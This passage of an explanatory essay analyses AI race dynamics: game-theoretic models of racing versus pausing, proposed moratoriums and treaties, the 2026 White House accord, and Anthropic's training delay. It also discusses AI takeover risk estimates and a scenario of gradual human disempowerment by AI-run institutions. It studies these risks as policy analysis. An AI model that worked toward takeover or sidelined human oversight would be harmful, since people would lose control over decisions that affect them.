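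The example assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a lone racer instead ran a 20 percent risk, because nobody was pressing it to hurry, and two racers ran a 40 percent risk, pausing would be better whatever the other developer did. A developer that paused would get 5 instead of 4 if the other paused, and −4 instead of −5 if the other raced.

### Cutting corners

Real developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's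 success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero where that formula would give a negative number. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the formula is different and the risk is higher. These are the results when skill counts for as much as cutting corners (μ = 1):

| | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
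|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does more information about rivals' progress, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Taken at face value, this counts against the outside inspections that most people worried about AI want.

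However, the teams in that model choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. They race if the risk is low and keep to the pace of safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome can last. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. AI companies revise their plans every few months, so their model is probably a better guide to what inspections would do.

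The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, and a disaster costs them only their future profits. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. By the model's formula, the two firms do better if both race than if both hold back, unless the risk of disaster is above about 10 percent a year. Hardly anyone else would accept such a risk, so firms that coordinated perfectly with each other could still endanger everyone.

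### Whether a moratorium could hold

Governments have more to lose than their profits. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar game to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.) In their model, racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They measure the cost of losing control as a multiple of what a state gains by winning safely. If two evenly matched states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and both know fairly well what building superintelligence would take, their formulas give these results:

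| Cost of losing control | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other, and both race if they don't |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

Most people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A government that believed the risk of extinction was 15 percent should therefore pause without waiting for a treaty. No government has done this, which suggests that leaders don't believe the risk is that high or that the model omits something important. Roussel and colleagues mention one possible omission, that a president facing an election every four years may not act in the country's long-term interest.

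*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that players will race however large the catastrophe is. The two-developer example shows how this can happen. Against a rival that races, pausing yields −20p and racing yields 5 − 25p, so racing is better by 5(1 − p). If the catastrophe meant a loss of 2,000 instead of 20, the difference would be the same, because a developer that paused would suffer that loss too. In the game of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, and if it wins it does so safely, so a single state's caution reduces everyone's risk.

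Whether developers race depends on the size of the prize as well as the size of the catastrophe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticize the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to build human-level AI before its rivals do. Among other things, they question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If a lone racer in the two-developer example could win only 7 instead of 10, mutual pausing would be stable at any risk above about 7 percent. Politicians who insist the winner will take everything make the race harder to stop, even if they are wrong.

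### How hard would an agreement be?

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, challenges the common belief that restraint is hopeless. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and all run companies building it. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She suggests that if they all decided they wanted a mutual pause, they could get one and work out how to police it. The leader of China would have to agree too, but she doubts that he is beyond reason or wants nothing they could offer.

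Events later that year partly answered her. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh report, but no mutual pause followed. The four men may have different risks in mind, and none of them can bind the other companies that might overtake them. American antitrust law also makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back a product. Grace is right that people often cite "arms race" pressures without saying what they are. Naming these obstacles makes them look less inevitable, since a government could remove the antitrust problem with one statute.

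Some people who lobby governments about AI risk think political will is what's missing. In their experience, many officials have never weighed the danger because nobody has discussed it with them. They therefore expect another hundred meetings with officials to do more than another research paper on treaty design. Ryan Greenblatt has tried to estimate what more political will could achieve. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if companies and governments continue with roughly today's effort, and at about 19 percent with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. These are one forecaster's guesses, and his first estimate for the agreement was 7 percent.

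The public seems more willing than officials to restrain AI. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice, and support might fall once people heard what they would have to give up.

Many opponents of a treaty think it would fail even with public support. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence. This is a good objection to stopping alone, but it doesn't show that China would refuse to stop as part of a deal.

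Jerry Kaplan's Persuasion article *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that nobody could say what an international ban on superintelligence covers. According to Kaplan, no test separates a superintelligent system from today's systems, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. He was replying to Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and had called for a treaty banning superintelligence, also in Persuasion. Miotti would use satellite images and other intelligence to look for large data centers. Kaplan answers that the same buildings can stream films or process shopping orders, and that assuming otherwise is like assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs.

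Coast guards don't assume that, but they do stop and search speedboats. Inspectors inside a data center could learn much more about its use than a satellite can. The most advanced chips are also easier to trace than drugs, because they all depend on machines from one Dutch company. A treaty could avoid the problem of definition by limiting something measurable. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, favors capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Kaplan's objection still has some force, because a cap would also stop harmless research, and inspectors who count chips could miss a better algorithm.

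More fundamentally, Kaplan questions whether there is anything to prevent. He thinks AI is far more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for example by designing vaccines, and that a ban might block the tools we need. Suppose the lost benefits make mutual pausing worth only 3 to each developer instead of 5. Racing against a developer that pauses is then the better choice at any risk below 23 percent. Below 8 percent, both developers are better off racing than pausing, so they have no coordination problem to solve. Someone who believes the risk is this low disagrees with Miotti about the danger rather than failing to cooperate, and better diplomacy will not change their mind.

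### What companies and governments have tried

At the White House on September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it leaves open later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December, Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the month to form safety teams and hire outside auditors.

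The accord may make racing safer, but it doesn't call for less racing. In the two-developer example, reducing the risk from 20 percent to 15 percent raises the expected payoff of racing from 0 to 1.25 for each developer. But it also takes the risk below 1/6, so a pause that would have been stable at 20 percent no longer is. That pause would have given each developer an expected payoff of 5. Safer racing is still an improvement because nobody is pausing now, but a government that wanted a pause later would have to enforce it.

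The United States and China have gone less far. In September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that he gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

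A hotline is valuable because it can keep one country from mistaking another's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons nine years later, which is longer than many forecasters expect superintelligence to take.

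Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

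In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. The 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, and the wait Amodei wants in law would postpone it by about two months.

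Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals and Lifland compares it with the time the world needs. A company that slows down alone takes most of the loss itself and produces a small benefit that everyone shares, like a fish farmer who installs a filter. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the only safe course is to stop. He writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the new proposal is more like slowing to 85.

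Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on news of the delay. One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that investors will abandon any company that shows restraint. Investors haven't yet had to react to restraint that makes a company lose its lead.

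Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first. Lifland and his colleagues want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious, followed by a negotiated slowdown. If China refused, they would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. They disagree with Amodei largely about how long it will take to make AI safe. If it takes five more years of research, a lead of 6 to 12 months over China covers at most a fifth of that, and only an agreement can provide the rest. If it takes one more year, America could perhaps manage alone.

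The group's July proposal, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. A month later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that American rules could come before an international deal. They argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies learn from American models and would have fewer advances to copy or steal. If so, America would lose less of its lead by slowing down first than the two-developer example assumes, which would make it easier to begin.

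### Losing influence without a takeover

A failure to coordinate could also harm humanity without a rogue superintelligence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of America's national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of its spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even when people don't vote, strike or shop elsewhere, institutions that depend on them have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

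If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep close human oversight to lose business to companies that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to listen to its citizens. Their scenario doesn't require any AI to rebel or want power. In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

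Kulveit and colleagues think people might not manage to notice their loss of influence and coordinate to stop it, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend in others. Voters could pass laws to protect wages, for example, but companies that no longer need workers will have more money to spend on politics and more reason to oppose those laws. The paper concludes that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing the process.

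The argument for gradual disempowerment relies partly on the critics' own belief that people can't act together even when they can see what is wrong. Someone who dismisses an AI takeover because of that belief should therefore find gradual disempowerment more plausible than most people do.

The argument is weaker about the order of events. People will still have votes when AI starts to replace their labor, and they could use them early to tax AI profits or to take a share in AI companies. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. Many of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government stops depending on taxpayers, provided they exist beforehand. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to do most of the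 country's work, which would not be true in the AI scenario. Slow adoption of AI would give voters more time to act while they still had influence.

### Who gains from the warning

James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, thinks talk of superintelligence is a way of gaining power. In his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), he observes that the people who warn most loudly about such machines are often the ones building them. He argues that they justify enormous investments and escape ordinary regulation by presenting themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. The claim that a less careful rival will build superintelligence first if they don't makes caution look reckless and rules out a real pause.

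O'Sullivan also thinks the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. Software in Amazon's warehouses tracks workers' movements and fires those who fall behind. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, watch violence and abuse all day to train AI filters. Governments could deal with these problems now, but he believes they focus on imaginary machines instead. He also argues that talk of saving humanity gives way to money, and cites OpenAI as evidence. Its board fired Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candor, but employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days.

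Defenders can accept much of this account of the companies. Someone can believe superintelligence would be dangerous without concluding that they should build it first. MIRI believes it would be dangerous and wants governments to stop the companies from building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing it. The warning could also be true even if the companies that repeat it profit from it.

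The claim that the warnings crowd out other concerns is also doubtful. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on governing AI, about 7 percent mentioned loss of control or something similar, and fewer than 1 percent mentioned human extinction. But O'Sullivan could reply that governments give more attention to safety teams and White House ceremonies than to warehouse workers.

The companies' sincerity is harder to judge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation for its own benefit. He has since proposed letting the government block the training of dangerous models, including Anthropic's. A company that sincerely feared its own products would ask for that, but so might a market leader that could afford inspectors more easily than its smaller rivals could. A better test would be whether a company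 supports rules that would hurt it more than its competitors, such as a cap on computing power when it has the most.

O'Sullivan's proposals don't depend on settling this. He wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, citizens to have a real say in how institutions use AI, and international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. People who fear superintelligence ask for many of the same things. If he is right that companies use the danger as an excuse to race, their voluntary promises offer little protection, and the case for limits that somebody else enforces is stronger.
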